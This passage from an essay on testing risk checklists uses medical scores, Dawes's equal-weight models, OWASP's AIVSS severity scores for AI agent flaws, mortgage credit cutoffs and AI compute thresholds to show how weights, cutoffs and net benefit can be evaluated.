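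They then tested it on successively larger groups. The first study covered 122 patients, according to *The Fast and the Furious*, a review of ways to rule out heart attacks quickly. Within six weeks, 1 of 39 patients with 0 to 3 points had a serious event, such as a heart attack, an operation to reopen an artery, or death, as did 12 of 59 with 4 to 6 points and 16 of 22 with 7 to 10. In a second study of 880 patients, the c statistic was 0.90, as Backus, Six and colleagues (2011) report in *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain*.

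*A prospective validation of the HEART score for chest pain patients* (Backus, Six and colleagues, 2013), the largest of the three tests, followed 2,388 patients at ten Dutch hospitals. Events occurred in 1.7 per cent of the low band, 16.6 per cent of the middle band and 50.1 per cent of the high band, and the c statistic was 0.83. The bands kept their order from the first study to the third, but the event rate in the high band fell from 73 per cent to 50. A hospital that had quoted the first figure, which came from only 22 patients, would have badly overstated the danger.

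HEART also ranked patients better than two established scores, TIMI (0.75) and GRACE (0.70). The comparison gives HEART an advantage, because TIMI and GRACE were designed for patients already diagnosed with a heart problem.

The 2013 paper gives the number of patients at each level of each item, so readers can check whether 2 points mean the same thing across items. The percentages are the shares of patients who had an event.

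| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Slightly suspicious: 4% | Moderately suspicious: 15% | Highly suspicious: 36% |
| ECG | Normal: 10% | Unspecific changes: 18% | Clear sign of reduced blood flow: 38% |
| Age | 45 or under: 4% | 46 to 64: 17% | 65 or over: 23% |
| Risk factors | None: 8% | One or two: 14% | Three or more, or known artery disease: 21% |
| Troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) | Normal: 11% | Up to 3 times normal: 38% | 3 times normal or more: 67% |

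Higher scores on every item go with higher odds of an event, but the size of the increase varies widely. Going from 0 to 2 points multiplies the odds by about 17 for troponin and by about 3 for risk factors. These ratios overstate each item's contribution to the total, since patients with high troponin often have abnormal ECGs too.

Fitting all the weights together deals with that overlap. Backus, Six and colleagues (2016), in *Prognostic factors in chest pain patients*, did this with the same 2,388 patients, and the c statistic rose only from 0.83 to 0.85. Even this gain may be an overestimate, because they compared the two versions on the same patients they had used to fit the new weights. The new weights improved calibration slightly. They gave more net benefit only for decisions made at risks above 25 per cent, while doctors mostly use HEART to decide whom to send home, at a risk of about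 2 per cent. The original score did better on a measure that counts how many patients move to a more suitable risk group.

The team concluded that the data support the original weights. *Applying the HEART score is safe and saves* (Appelman and Doevendans, 2022) goes further and describes the fit as a "99% match". However, Doevendans helped to test the score, and the reweighted version was measurably better in some respects.

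The study probably makes the score look more accurate than it is, for two reasons. Doctors diagnose heart attacks partly from troponin, and they decide on artery procedures after seeing the ECG and troponin results, both of which HEART counts. Most of the patients with events had such a procedure. The items therefore helped to produce some of the outcomes they predicted, much as auditors who rely on a checklist produce findings that match it. An AI checklist would have the same problem if it were tested against the outcome "the board ordered changes" and the board had read the scores.

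HEART also built on established knowledge. Cardiologists had known for decades that age, abnormal ECGs and raised troponin predict heart attacks, so they were unlikely to choose a useless item or score one in the wrong direction. People who write checklists for AI agents have no comparable knowledge to draw on, so their first guesses deserve less trust.

### Child-Pugh and MELD: when judgement decided who got a liver

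The Child-Pugh score began in 1964 as a way for two American surgeons, Charles Child and Jeremiah Turcotte, to judge how well patients with liver disease would survive an operation. A British team led by Pugh revised it in 1973. It gives 1 to 3 points for each of five items: bilirubin (a waste product that builds up when the liver fails), albumin (a protein the liver makes), blood clotting, fluid in the abdomen, and confusion caused by liver failure. The surgeons chose the items and cutoffs by judgement.

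From 1998, the US transplant system used the score to sort people with chronic liver disease into broad urgency groups. This new use exposed three weaknesses that had mattered less to a surgeon assessing one patient:

- **Subjective items.** Doctors judged the amount of fluid and the degree of confusion at the bedside, and treatment could change both. A doctor who wanted a patient to move up the list had an incentive to round up.
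- **Few levels.** Any bilirubin above 3 milligrams per decilitre got 3 points, so a patient at 4 and a patient at 30 scored the same.
- **Waiting time as the tiebreaker.** The groups were so large that the time a patient had spent on the list often decided who came first. Doctors had a reason to list patients early, and time on the list said little about who would die soonest.

A federal rule that took effect in 2000 told the transplant system to rely on objective medical criteria and give less weight to waiting time. In February 2002 the system switched to MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease. Researchers led by the Mayo Clinic had fitted its weights to the survival of 231 patients who underwent a procedure to relieve pressure in the liver's veins. The 2002 version needed only three blood tests:

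- MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR, a measure of clotting) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine, a measure of kidney function) + 6.43

Under MELD, raising bilirubin from 4 to 30 adds 3.78 × ln(7.5), or almost 8 points, on a scale that runs from 6 to 40. In a 2003 study of 3,437 people on the waiting list, led by Russell Wiesner, MELD had a c statistic of 0.83 for death within three months, compared with 0.76 for Child-Pugh. The gain can't be credited to the fitted weights alone, because MELD also dropped the subjective items and used the exact laboratory values. A Child-Pugh score with those two changes might have closed much of the gap.

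The transplant system has since revised MELD twice. Low sodium in the blood also predicts death, and a 2008 analysis estimated that including it in the score might have prevented about 7 per cent of deaths on the waiting list. The system added sodium in 2016. The original formula also put women at an unfair disadvantage, because they tend to have less muscle and therefore produce less creatinine. A woman with a creatinine of 1.0 can have kidneys as weak as those of a man at 1.3, yet the formula gave her 2.5 points fewer. To correct this, the 2023 version, MELD 3.0, adds 1.33 points for women. It also includes albumin again and recalculates the other weights.

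Some numbers in the system were always set by judgment. Blood tests don't show the danger that a liver tumour will grow until a transplant can no longer help, so in 2002 patients with early liver cancer received a fixed 24 or 29 points, depending on the stage. They then got a disproportionate share of the livers, and about a year later the transplant system cut the points to 20 and 24. It could correct them quickly because it recorded what happened to everyone on the list. Weights fitted to data are also provisional, because they reflect the patients and treatments of the years the data came from.

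### Equal weights often do nearly as well

The small gain from reweighting HEART fits a pattern that the psychologist Robyn Dawes described in 1979, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. A "proper" model has weights fitted to predict the outcome as well as possible. An "improper" model gets its weights another way, such as by intuition or by weighting every item equally. The table shows two of the examples in which Dawes compared these models with each other and with human judges, and gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes.

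| Prediction | Cases and items | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students' grades | 90 students, 10 items | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Whether patients had a neurosis or a psychosis | 861 patients, 11 items | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Equal weights beat the judges both times. They also slightly beat the fitted weights for the students, because 90 cases are too few to estimate ten weights well and the fitted weights partly reflected chance patterns. With 861 patients, the estimates were much steadier, and the fitted weights clearly beat the equal ones.

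Equal weights work this well because different sets of weights usually produce similar totals. The three-item AI checklist gives 3, 2 and 1 points. If the items vary equally and are uncorrelated, its total has a correlation of 0.93 with a total that gives every item 1 point. If systems that have one feature tend to have the others, with a correlation of 0.3 between each pair of items, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.97. If the items tend to exclude each other, with correlations of −0.3, it falls to 0.81 and the choice of weights matters more.

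The finding depends on several conditions, and a drafter can check most of them without outcome data.

- **Every item points the right way.** If "has a human reviewer" adds a risk point when reviewers actually prevent incidents, equal weighting makes the score worse.
- **The items are on comparable scales.** An item that runs from 0 to 10 will swamp one that runs from 0 to 1, even if the drafter calls them equal.
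- **Most items matter.** If only two of ten unrelated items affect risk, the correlation between the equal-weight total and the total of those two is just 0.45.
- **No two items ask the same thing.** "Uses external tools" and "can call other software" count one feature twice.
- **Risk adds up.** An agent may be dangerous only if it can both read untrusted email and make payments. No set of weights for two separate items captures that, so the checklist needs an item for the combination.

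Equal weighting also fails when one item, such as a medical device's known tendency to deliver fatal doses, should override the total.

Two totals can be highly correlated and still disagree at a cutoff. Three yes-or-no questions give eight possible kinds of deployment, and the 3, 2, 1 checklist with a cutoff of 3 treats seven of them the same way as an equal-weight checklist with a cutoff of 2. The two differ only on systems that act without approval but don't handle sensitive data or face the public, such as the agent that tidies an internal calendar. The company can therefore stop arguing about weights and ask whether that one group of agents should go to the review board.

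### How much AIVSS depends on single ratings

AIVSS, OWASP's score for flaws in AI agents, is an equal-weight score of the kind Dawes studied. It uses ten factors to raise a flaw's CVSS score. No outcomes are available to test it against, so the next best test is a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes one input at a time and checks whether the result changes.

The goal manipulation example, in which an attacker slowly steers an online assistant, has a CVSS score of 2.1 and a factor sum of 6.5, which give an overall score of 7.1, or High. Lowering any single factor by half a point reduces the sum to 6.0. The uplift is then 7.9 × 0.60 × 0.97, or 4.6, and the overall score is 6.7, or Medium.

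A second assessor might well choose such a lower rating. OWASP gives the example a full point for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goals. But its rubric reserves the full point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. Agents that can update only their own prompts or settings get half a point, and the assistant seems to fit that description better.

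Conversely, the example about poisoned memory scores 8.9, and raising one factor by half a point makes it 9.1, which is Critical. The other eight examples stay in the same band after any single half-point change.

Assessors could disagree about more than one factor if they read the instructions differently. Under the rubric, assessors rate the agent, for instance on whether natural language drives its planning, but in some of the worked examples the ratings describe the flaw instead. An agent that fails to keep proper logs gets 0 for both natural language and context, on the grounds that the fault lies in the code. If that agent plans in natural language and draws on broad context, an assessor who followed the rubric would give both factors 1, raising the sum from 6.5 to 8.5 and the score from 8.3 (High) to 9.2 (Critical).

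OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, but says that the difference between, say, 6.8 and 7.2 is still meaningful because it crosses a cutoff. In the goal manipulation example, changing one factor by half a point moves the score by 0.38, almost the full gap between 6.8 and 7.2. An assessor could report "7.1, Medium if any factor is half a point lower" to show that the band is uncertain.

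### Changing all ten weights at once

Varying the weights tests the drafters' choice to make them equal. The analyst draws ten random weights that add up to 10, as the equal weights do, then recalculates every example's score and counts how many examples change band. The analyst repeats this thousands of times. For the results below, every possible set of weights was equally likely and the ratings stayed fixed.

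| Example | Published score | Sets of weights that change the band | New band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory manipulation | 8.9 (High) | 45% | Critical |
| Goal manipulation | 7.1 (High) | 43% | Medium |
| Interaction with critical systems | 9.2 (Critical) | 24% | High |
| Identity impersonation | 9.3 (Critical) | 14% | High |
| Untraceability | 8.3 (High) | 11% | Mostly Critical |
| Cascading failures | 9.4 (Critical) | 3% | High |
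| The other four | 9.7 to 10.0 (Critical) | Almost none | |

On average, 1.4 of the ten examples change band. Three cannot change band because their CVSS scores are already above 9.0 and the factors can only raise them. A long debate about the weights would therefore be wasted effort for most of these flaws.

Such a wide range of weights is a harsh test because one factor can count many times as much as another. If each weight can vary only between 0.5 and 1.5 times its current value, goal manipulation still becomes Medium in about a third of cases, and memory manipulation becomes Critical in a little over a fifth. These two examples need either better evidence on the weights or a band that reflects the uncertainty.

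This kind of test can show that a result is fragile, but not that it is right. All ten examples could keep their bands under every set of weights and still be in the wrong bands if the factors have little to do with which agents attackers harm.

### Comparing AIVSS with its contributors' opinions

In December 2025, OWASP surveyed contributors to the project about the relative severity of the ten risks. It calls the result an external validation signal, which overstates the respondents' independence, but their ranking can still be compared with the published scores.

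| Risk | Place in the survey | Place in OWASP's own list | Example score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control violation | 1 | 2 | 9.7 |
| Interaction with critical systems | 2 | 7 | 9.2 |
| Goal manipulation | 3 | 10 | 7.1 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 4 | 4 | 10.0 |
| Tool misuse | 5 | 1 | 9.9 |
| Memory manipulation | 6 | 6 | 8.9 |
| Supply chain | 7 | 8 | 9.7 |
| Identity impersonation | 8 | 5 | 9.3 |
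| Untraceability | 9 | 9 | 8.3 |
| Cascading failures | 10 | 3 | 9.4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For each risk, the analyst squares the difference between its two ranks. Here the squares add up to 143.5, so the correlation is about 1 − (6 × 143.5) / (10 × 99), or 0.13. Two random orderings of ten items would have a correlation at least this far from zero about seven times in ten.

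The result is weak evidence against the formula. OWASP describes the survey results in prose and places several risks in loose groups, so the order within a group is partly a guess. If the risks in each group count as tied, the correlation is 0.03. The average ratings of the ten risks also covered only 31 per cent of the available range, so adjacent ranks may reflect tiny differences of opinion.

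The third reason matters most. Each score applies to one example scenario, whereas the contributors ranked each category as a whole. They ranked goal manipulation highly because a manipulated agent could cause irreversible harm in financial or safety-critical systems, but the scored example is an assistant that gives inaccurate answers. Leaving out goal manipulation raises the correlation to 0.39.

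OWASP says its list orders the ten risks from most to least severe, as assessed by experts. That order correlates at 0.75 with the example scores but at only 0.09 with the survey. Possibly the people who ordered the list also wrote and rated the examples, so their opinions shaped both. Whatever the cause, the match between the list and the scores is not independent support for the formula, and the survey provides none.

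A better test would have experts rank the same scenarios that assessors score. OWASP could write three scenarios for each risk, one mild, one moderate and one severe. One group of experts would rank the 30 scenarios by how urgently they need fixing, without seeing any scores. Several assessors from a second group would rate the factors independently, which would also show how well they agree. The analyst could then compare the experts' ranking with the scores under equal weights, under random weights, and with the factors left out. If the CVSS scores alone matched the experts' ranking as well as AIVSS did, the ten factors would add work for assessors without improving the ranking.

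## Testing the cutoffs

After a company decides how many points each checklist item is worth, it still has to decide which total scores require review by the board. Moving that cutoff by one point changes what happens to every system with the affected score, so the cutoff needs its own test even if the weights are good.

### What a cutoff discards

On the three-item checklist, a public chatbot that handles medical records scores 3. An autonomous agent with the same records and public access scores 6, and an internal tool with only the records scores 2. If the cutoff is 3 and the board sees only "review" or "no review", the chatbot looks the same as the agent and very different from the internal tool.

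Medical researchers lose information in the same way when they split patients into "high" and "low". Splitting at the median weakens a study as much as discarding a third of its data, according to *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006). If a company tests its checklist on 300 deployments but records only whether each one scored above or below the median, it is therefore about as likely to detect a link with incidents as if it had kept the full scores of 200. In one model of liver disease that Altman and Royston cite, exact bilirubin values explained 31 per cent more of the variation between patients than a median split did.

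Few researchers explain why they accept this loss. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, a systematic review of 118 studies, found that 67 cut at least one continuous measurement into categories and that 56 of those gave no reason.

AI checklists often apply two cutoffs. The first turns a quantity, such as the number of people a system affects, into a yes or no, and the second turns the total score into a band. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* advises keeping measurements continuous while building a model and forming risk groups afterwards, if anyone needs them. A board that has to sort 40 proposals in an afternoon does need them, but the company can still record the raw answers and the total next to the band. This takes very little effort and lets a later analyst test a different cutoff.

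### Why an "optimal" cutoff looks better than it is

An analyst with past data can try every cutoff and keep the one that best separates systems that had incidents from those that did not. Cancer researchers often did this to decide which level of a tumour marker counted as high, and Altman, Lausen and colleagues warned against it in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors* (1994).

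Searching for the best cutoff makes false findings more likely. Researchers usually report a P value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as theirs if the marker had nothing to do with the outcome. If they accept anything below 0.05, a useless marker passes one time in 20 when they test a single cutoff, and more often when they try dozens. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, puts the resulting rate of false findings at about 40 per cent, and estimates that a P value of 0.002 from such a search is only as convincing as an ordinary 0.05. Correcting one published marker's P value for the search raised it from 0.0224 to 0.29.

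Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor after Selection*, demonstrated the effect with records of 109 breast cancer patients. The marker was the share of tumour cells that were copying their DNA. They shuffled the marker values among the patients at random, which destroyed any real link with survival, and then searched for the best cutoff. In 100 repetitions, the search produced a "significant" cutoff 44 times. After a correction for the searching, the number fell to 5, as it should. In the unshuffled data, patients on one side of the best cutoff seemed to have more than twice the risk of relapse or death of those on the other. The P value for this difference was 0.007 before the correction and 0.123 after it.

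A cutoff based on noise will change when the data change. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, a 2026 study of a possible marker for brain tumours, searched for the best cutoff in three groups of patients. High values seemed harmful in two groups and protective in the third, and no result remained significant after correction.

Cutoffs can also vary between samples when the link between score and risk is real. According to *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?*, studies of heart patients report different "optimal" cutoffs almost entirely because their patients have different average values. If a bank's deployments average 2 points on a checklist and a hospital's average 4, the same search could produce different cutoffs for each, even if a given score meant the same risk in both places.

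The 3, 2, 1 checklist has only six possible cutoffs, so searching for the best one can introduce less bias than it would on a scale from 0.0 to 10.0. An analyst can avoid most of the remaining bias by fixing the cutoff before looking at the outcomes, or by choosing it on one set of deployments and measuring its performance on another. Analysts who search should report how many cutoffs they tried.

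### Net benefit

An unbiased estimate of how many harmful systems a cutoff catches still doesn't show whether it is a good cutoff, because a lower one always catches at least as many. Net benefit puts the catches and the false alarms into one number:

- Net benefit = (true alarms ÷ all cases) − (false alarms ÷ all cases) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the risk at which review becomes worthwhile. A board that would review a system with a 10 per cent chance of causing harm, but not one with 9 per cent, has a p of 0.10. The fraction p ÷ (1 − p) is then 1/9, so nine needless reviews cancel out the benefit of catching one harmful system. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares this calculation to an importer's profit, where true alarms are income, false alarms are expenditure and p sets the exchange rate.

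Suppose a group of companies has followed 1,000 deployments, of which 50 turned out to be harmful.

| | Lower cutoff | Higher cutoff | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to review | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmful systems caught | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| False alarms | 160 | 70 | 950 |
| Net benefit at p = 0.05 | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0 |
| Net benefit at p = 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.022 | −0.056 |
| Net benefit at p = 0.20 | 0 | 0.013 | −0.188 |

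At p = 0.10, the lower cutoff's net benefit is 40/1,000 − (160/1,000 × 1/9), or 0.022. This is equivalent to finding 22 harmful systems in every 1,000 with no needless reviews. The higher cutoff has the same net benefit. The lower cutoff has the higher net benefit at p = 0.05, but at p = 0.20 its net benefit falls to zero, the same as reviewing nothing, and the higher cutoff is better.

The tie falls at 0.10 because the lower cutoff sends 100 more deployments to review, 10 of them harmful. The choice of cutoff therefore depends on whether a group with a 10 per cent rate of harm is worth reviewing. A drafter can check this without the formula by dividing the number of harmful cases between two proposed cutoffs by the total number of cases between them.

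That count is often small. With 10 harmful systems in 100, the true rate could be from about 5 to 18 per cent, so a board whose p falls in that range cannot tell from the data which cutoff is better. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) recommends displaying this uncertainty. Vickers and colleagues think it matters less for the decision itself. They advise someone who has to choose today to generally take the option with the higher expected benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant, and to treat a wide interval as a reason to collect more data. Both pieces of advice suit a provisional cutoff, which the company has to use now and revise later.

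### Who should choose p

The value of p depends on the harm done by each kind of error. For a model with accurate risk estimates, Wynants and colleagues calculate p by dividing the harm of a needless intervention by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a needed one. For surgery on ovarian tumours, they set the harm of a needless operation at 5, based on the percentage of patients who suffer serious complications, and the benefit of a needed one at 80, so p is 5 / 85, or about 6 per cent.

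Suppose reviewing an AI system costs $5,000 and a harmful system does $100,000 of damage. The right cutoff then depends on how well the review works.

| Share of the damage that review prevents | Net gain from reviewing a harmful system | p | Better cutoff in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $95,000 | 5% | Lower |
| Half | $45,000 | 10% | Tie |
| A quarter | $20,000 | 20% | Higher |

A board that improves its reviews should lower its cutoff, because each review then does more good. Vickers and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a more effective treatment justifies treating people at lower risk.

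The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose reviews prevent all the damage, but the company bears only $25,000 of each $100,000 loss and its users bear the rest. On its own accounts, the company gains $20,000 from reviewing a harmful system, so its p is 20 per cent and it correctly prefers the higher cutoff. It saves $500,000 by skipping 100 reviews, but ten more harmful systems go out and do $1 million of damage, $750,000 of it to users.

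This is why neither the statistician nor the vendor should choose p alone. An analyst can fill in the table for any p, but the choice should be made by someone who answers to the people on both sides of the trade-off, such as a regulator or a board that includes representatives of the users. Wynants and colleagues note that in medicine, doctors' valuations tend to differ from those of patients, whose views ultimately matter more. The policy should then state p next to the cutoff, as in "We review at 3 points because we accept up to 19 needless reviews to catch one harmful system", so that a customer or an auditor can dispute the reason for the cutoff.

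The parties don't have to agree on one value. If the company says 8 per cent and a users' group says 2, the lower cutoff in the example does better than the higher one at both values, so they can adopt it without settling their disagreement.

With enough data, software can choose points and cutoffs together for a stated set of values of p. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, use whole-number points, so that the result still looks like a checklist, and set a separate cutoff for each p. One of their examples uses a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers to predict serious late payment. A group with 50 harmful deployments does not yet have enough data to use this method, because a program that searches over all the points and cutoffs has far more chances to fit noise than a researcher who tries cutoffs on a single marker.

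### Borrowed bands and multipliers

A new score may not cover the same range as the score whose cutoffs it borrows, though drafters usually assume it does. AIVSS, OWASP's score for flaws in AI agents, uses the CVSS bands, but its multiplier for strong mitigation lowers even a 10.0 to 6.7, so no strongly mitigated flaw can be rated High. With partial mitigation the maximum is 8.3, so no flaw can be rated Critical.

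OWASP's ten worked examples all assume no mitigation. Multiplying them out for the other two settings gives these bands:

| Mitigation | Critical | High | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or weak | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Partial | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Strong | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Under strong mitigation, an agent that gives inaccurate answers falls in the same band as a hijacked agent that controls all the others. The bands therefore fail to separate very different risks in the systems where a company has put in the most effort.

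A release gate at 7.0 then exempts any system whose mitigation an assessor rates "strong", however much harm the flaw could do. OWASP sets demanding requirements for that rating, including validated controls that hold under real operating conditions. But the assessor's judgement on that one question now outweighs the CVSS score and all ten factors about the agent, which gives a team in a hurry to release an incentive to seek a "strong" rating.

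The company could compare the score before mitigation with the gate and let the committee decide how much credit the controls deserve. Or it could keep the final score and set new cutoffs for it, using the harm rates between cutoffs as described above once it has them. Either way, someone should run the largest and smallest possible inputs through the formula before the company publishes the bands. That test takes a few minutes and needs no outcome data.

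### The 620 credit score

People also respond to cutoffs, and mortgage lending has the best-studied example. In 1995 Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the two companies that buy most ordinary American mortgages from lenders, sent lenders guidance on using credit scores. Freddie Mac's letter recommended a basic review for applicants who scored above 660, a comprehensive review from 620 to 660, and a cautious one below 620. These ranges were meant to guide how closely underwriters examined an application, but many lenders came to treat 620 as the line between customers they wanted and those they didn't.

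Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig studied that line in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010), using subprime mortgages that lenders had sold to investors and concentrating on loans with little documentation of the borrower's income. Judged by credit score, a borrower at 621 should be very slightly safer than one at 619. But loans just above 620 defaulted roughly 10 to 25 per cent more often than loans just below it, and there were about twice as many of them.

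They blamed securitisation, the bundling of loans for sale to investors. Investors followed a rule of thumb that made loans above 620 easier to sell. A lender that expected to sell a loan quickly had little reason to check what the score left out, such as whether the applicant's job was secure. Below 620 the lender might have to keep the loan, so it checked more carefully. Loans with full documentation, which left less for a lender to find out, did not show the same pattern.

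Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman explain the same jump differently in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2014). They argue that because careful screening costs money, lenders do it only when an applicant looks risky enough, and the 1995 guidance put that point at 620. Lenders would then screen harder below 620 whether or not they planned to sell the loan. Bubb and Kaufman's data included loans that lenders had kept, and at some cutoffs loan numbers and defaults jumped but the share of loans sold did not. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that easier sales caused the lax screening.

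Keys, Seru and Vig responded to an earlier version of the argument in 2012, saying that it mixed different markets. They found that lenders sold low-documentation subprime loans more often and faster when the borrower's score was above the cutoff. The dispute matters a great deal to securitisation regulators but less to people who write checklists, because both sides agree that lenders looked less closely at applicants just above 620, and that these applicants defaulted more than a smooth relation between score and risk would predict.

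An AI checklist can have the same effect. If the review board examines systems with 3 points or more, the team that owns a system with 2 may assume the system is safe and skip checks that it used to do. A cutoff can also change the answers, since a team whose system has one point too many has a reason to reinterpret the question about sensitive data to lower its score.

The 620 credit score cutoff lasted about thirty years. In November 2025 Fannie Mae dropped its minimum score of 620 for loans that go through its automated underwriting system. That system weighs the score with other information about the borrower instead of applying a single cutoff.

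### Using the jump as a test

The mortgage studies used regression discontinuity, which compares cases just below a cutoff with cases just above it. These cases are similar except for what the cutoff triggers, so if outcomes jump at the cutoff, the treatment on one side probably caused the jump.

Suppose 30 companies use a 100-point checklist and review every deployment with 60 points or more. They count the deployments they have to roll back for safety reasons within a year of release.

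| Score | Deployments | Rolled back |
|---|---|---|
| 58 to 59 | 400 | 24 (6%) |
| 60 to 61 | 400 | 12 (3%) |

The group with 60 or 61 points has far fewer rollbacks, although without the review it should have slightly more. This suggests that review prevents about half of the rollbacks among systems near the cutoff. The sample is only just large enough, since chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in 25. A proper analysis would also use scores further from the cutoff to estimate how risk rises with the score.

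The method works only if nobody can move cases across the cutoff, and uneven counts on either side are a sign that somebody has. If there were 600 deployments at 58 to 59 and 200 at 60 to 61, the most likely explanation would be that teams adjusted their answers to avoid review. Teams with something to hide would have the strongest reason to do this, so the group below the cutoff would look worse even if reviews achieved nothing.

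The jump includes the effects of everything that changes at the cutoff, which is what Keys and Bubb were arguing about. If reviewed systems also get closer monitoring, staff may notice more faults in them and roll more of them back, which would hide some of the benefit. The result covers only systems near 60 points, so it provides little evidence about whether reviews help at 90. A checklist with seven possible totals is too coarse for this test, because systems with 2 and 3 points differ by a whole risk factor.

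Where the method works, it also helps companies choose p, because it estimates how much of the damage review prevents. In the example, review prevents about half, so companies that had assumed it prevents all the damage should double their p.

### Training-compute thresholds

The best-known cutoffs in AI law use a single measurement, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate for a standard language model is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12), or 9.6 × 10^24 operations. With 8.4 trillion tokens, the total would pass 10^25, the cutoff in the EU's AI Act.

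| Rule | Cutoff | What happens above it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Developers report training plans and safety tests to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes "systemic risk", which brings duties to evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
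| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers publish transparency reports and report critical incidents; those with revenue above $500 million also publish a safety framework | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties for large developers | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

The 10^26 cutoff in the American order was explicitly provisional, applying only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions. The order was revoked before that happened. By then the same cutoff had appeared in SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 cutoff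 but imposed much lighter duties.

#### The case for counting operations

The AI Act's recitals describe training compute as one of the relevant approximations of what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of using it to set a cutoff. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Outsiders can check the amount used against a company's chips and training time. Reaching the cutoff is expensive, so the rule doesn't affect universities and small firms.

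Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as a first filter that selects models for closer examination, not to decide which safeguards a model needs. In terms of net benefit, this is an argument for a low p. Many false alarms are acceptable if each one means some paperwork and tests for a large company, while a miss could mean a widely available model that helps someone build a weapon. The American order followed this logic in one case, setting a far lower cutoff of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

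#### The case against

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed compute threshold to work. Better data and training methods let smaller models match older, larger ones. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it run longer on each question, which doesn't count as training.

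The EU's cutoff clearly missed models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Outside estimates put the training of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, at roughly 3 to 4 × 10^24 operations, well below the cutoff. DeepSeek then built its reasoning model R1 on V3, and R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest models available, on several mathematics and programming tests.

The AI Act partly addresses both kinds of error. A developer whose model is above the 10^25 cutoff must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the cutoff on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. The cutoff therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case. The American state laws have no such procedure for individual models, so a risky model that falls below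 their cutoff stays exempt until the law is changed.

No one has tested either number against outcomes. The mortgage method won't help because few models fall near either cutoff, and developers plan training runs long in advance, so a developer that expects to use 1.05 × 10^25 operations can trim the run to stay under 10^25. Evaluators could run a weaker test by giving models trained with 10^24 to 10^27 operations the same tests of dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or helping with biological weapons. They could then count how many dangerous models each cutoff would miss and how many harmless ones it would catch. Regulators would still have to choose p, but they could compare the errors from 10^25 and 10^26.

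The test would need to be repeated because a fixed compute cutoff catches more models each year as computing gets cheaper. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when changes in technology make that necessary, and SB 53 requires a state department to review California's definitions every year.

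Kumar and Manning also considered a cutoff that moves with the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which suits a regulator with a fixed number of staff. But a model would fall below the cutoff as soon as competitors trained larger ones, even though it was no less dangerous.

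## Testing the score in new settings and measuring whether its use helps

A checklist's weights and cutoffs can pass every test at one organisation and fail at another, even if the scoring is unchanged.

A cutoff may be less useful in a new setting because the cases there differ. Suppose one in ten of a bank's deployments with 3 points or more has a serious incident. A games studio copies the checklist, but its systems mostly suggest which level to play next, and only one in a hundred of those with 3 points or more has a serious incident. The checklist may still rank the studio's systems correctly, but the studio has to review about 100 systems for each harmful one it finds, while the bank has to review about ten.

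The raters may differ too. At the bank, two trained risk officers score every system, while at the studio each product team scores its own, knowing that a third point will delay the release by a month.

Using the checklist also changes what people do. If a board rejects or fixes the most dangerous proposals, a score that predicts incidents well will look like a poor predictor in later records. For example, if reviews prevent most of the incidents in the bank's high-scoring systems, those systems will look about as safe as the low-scoring ones.

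### The Epic sepsis model

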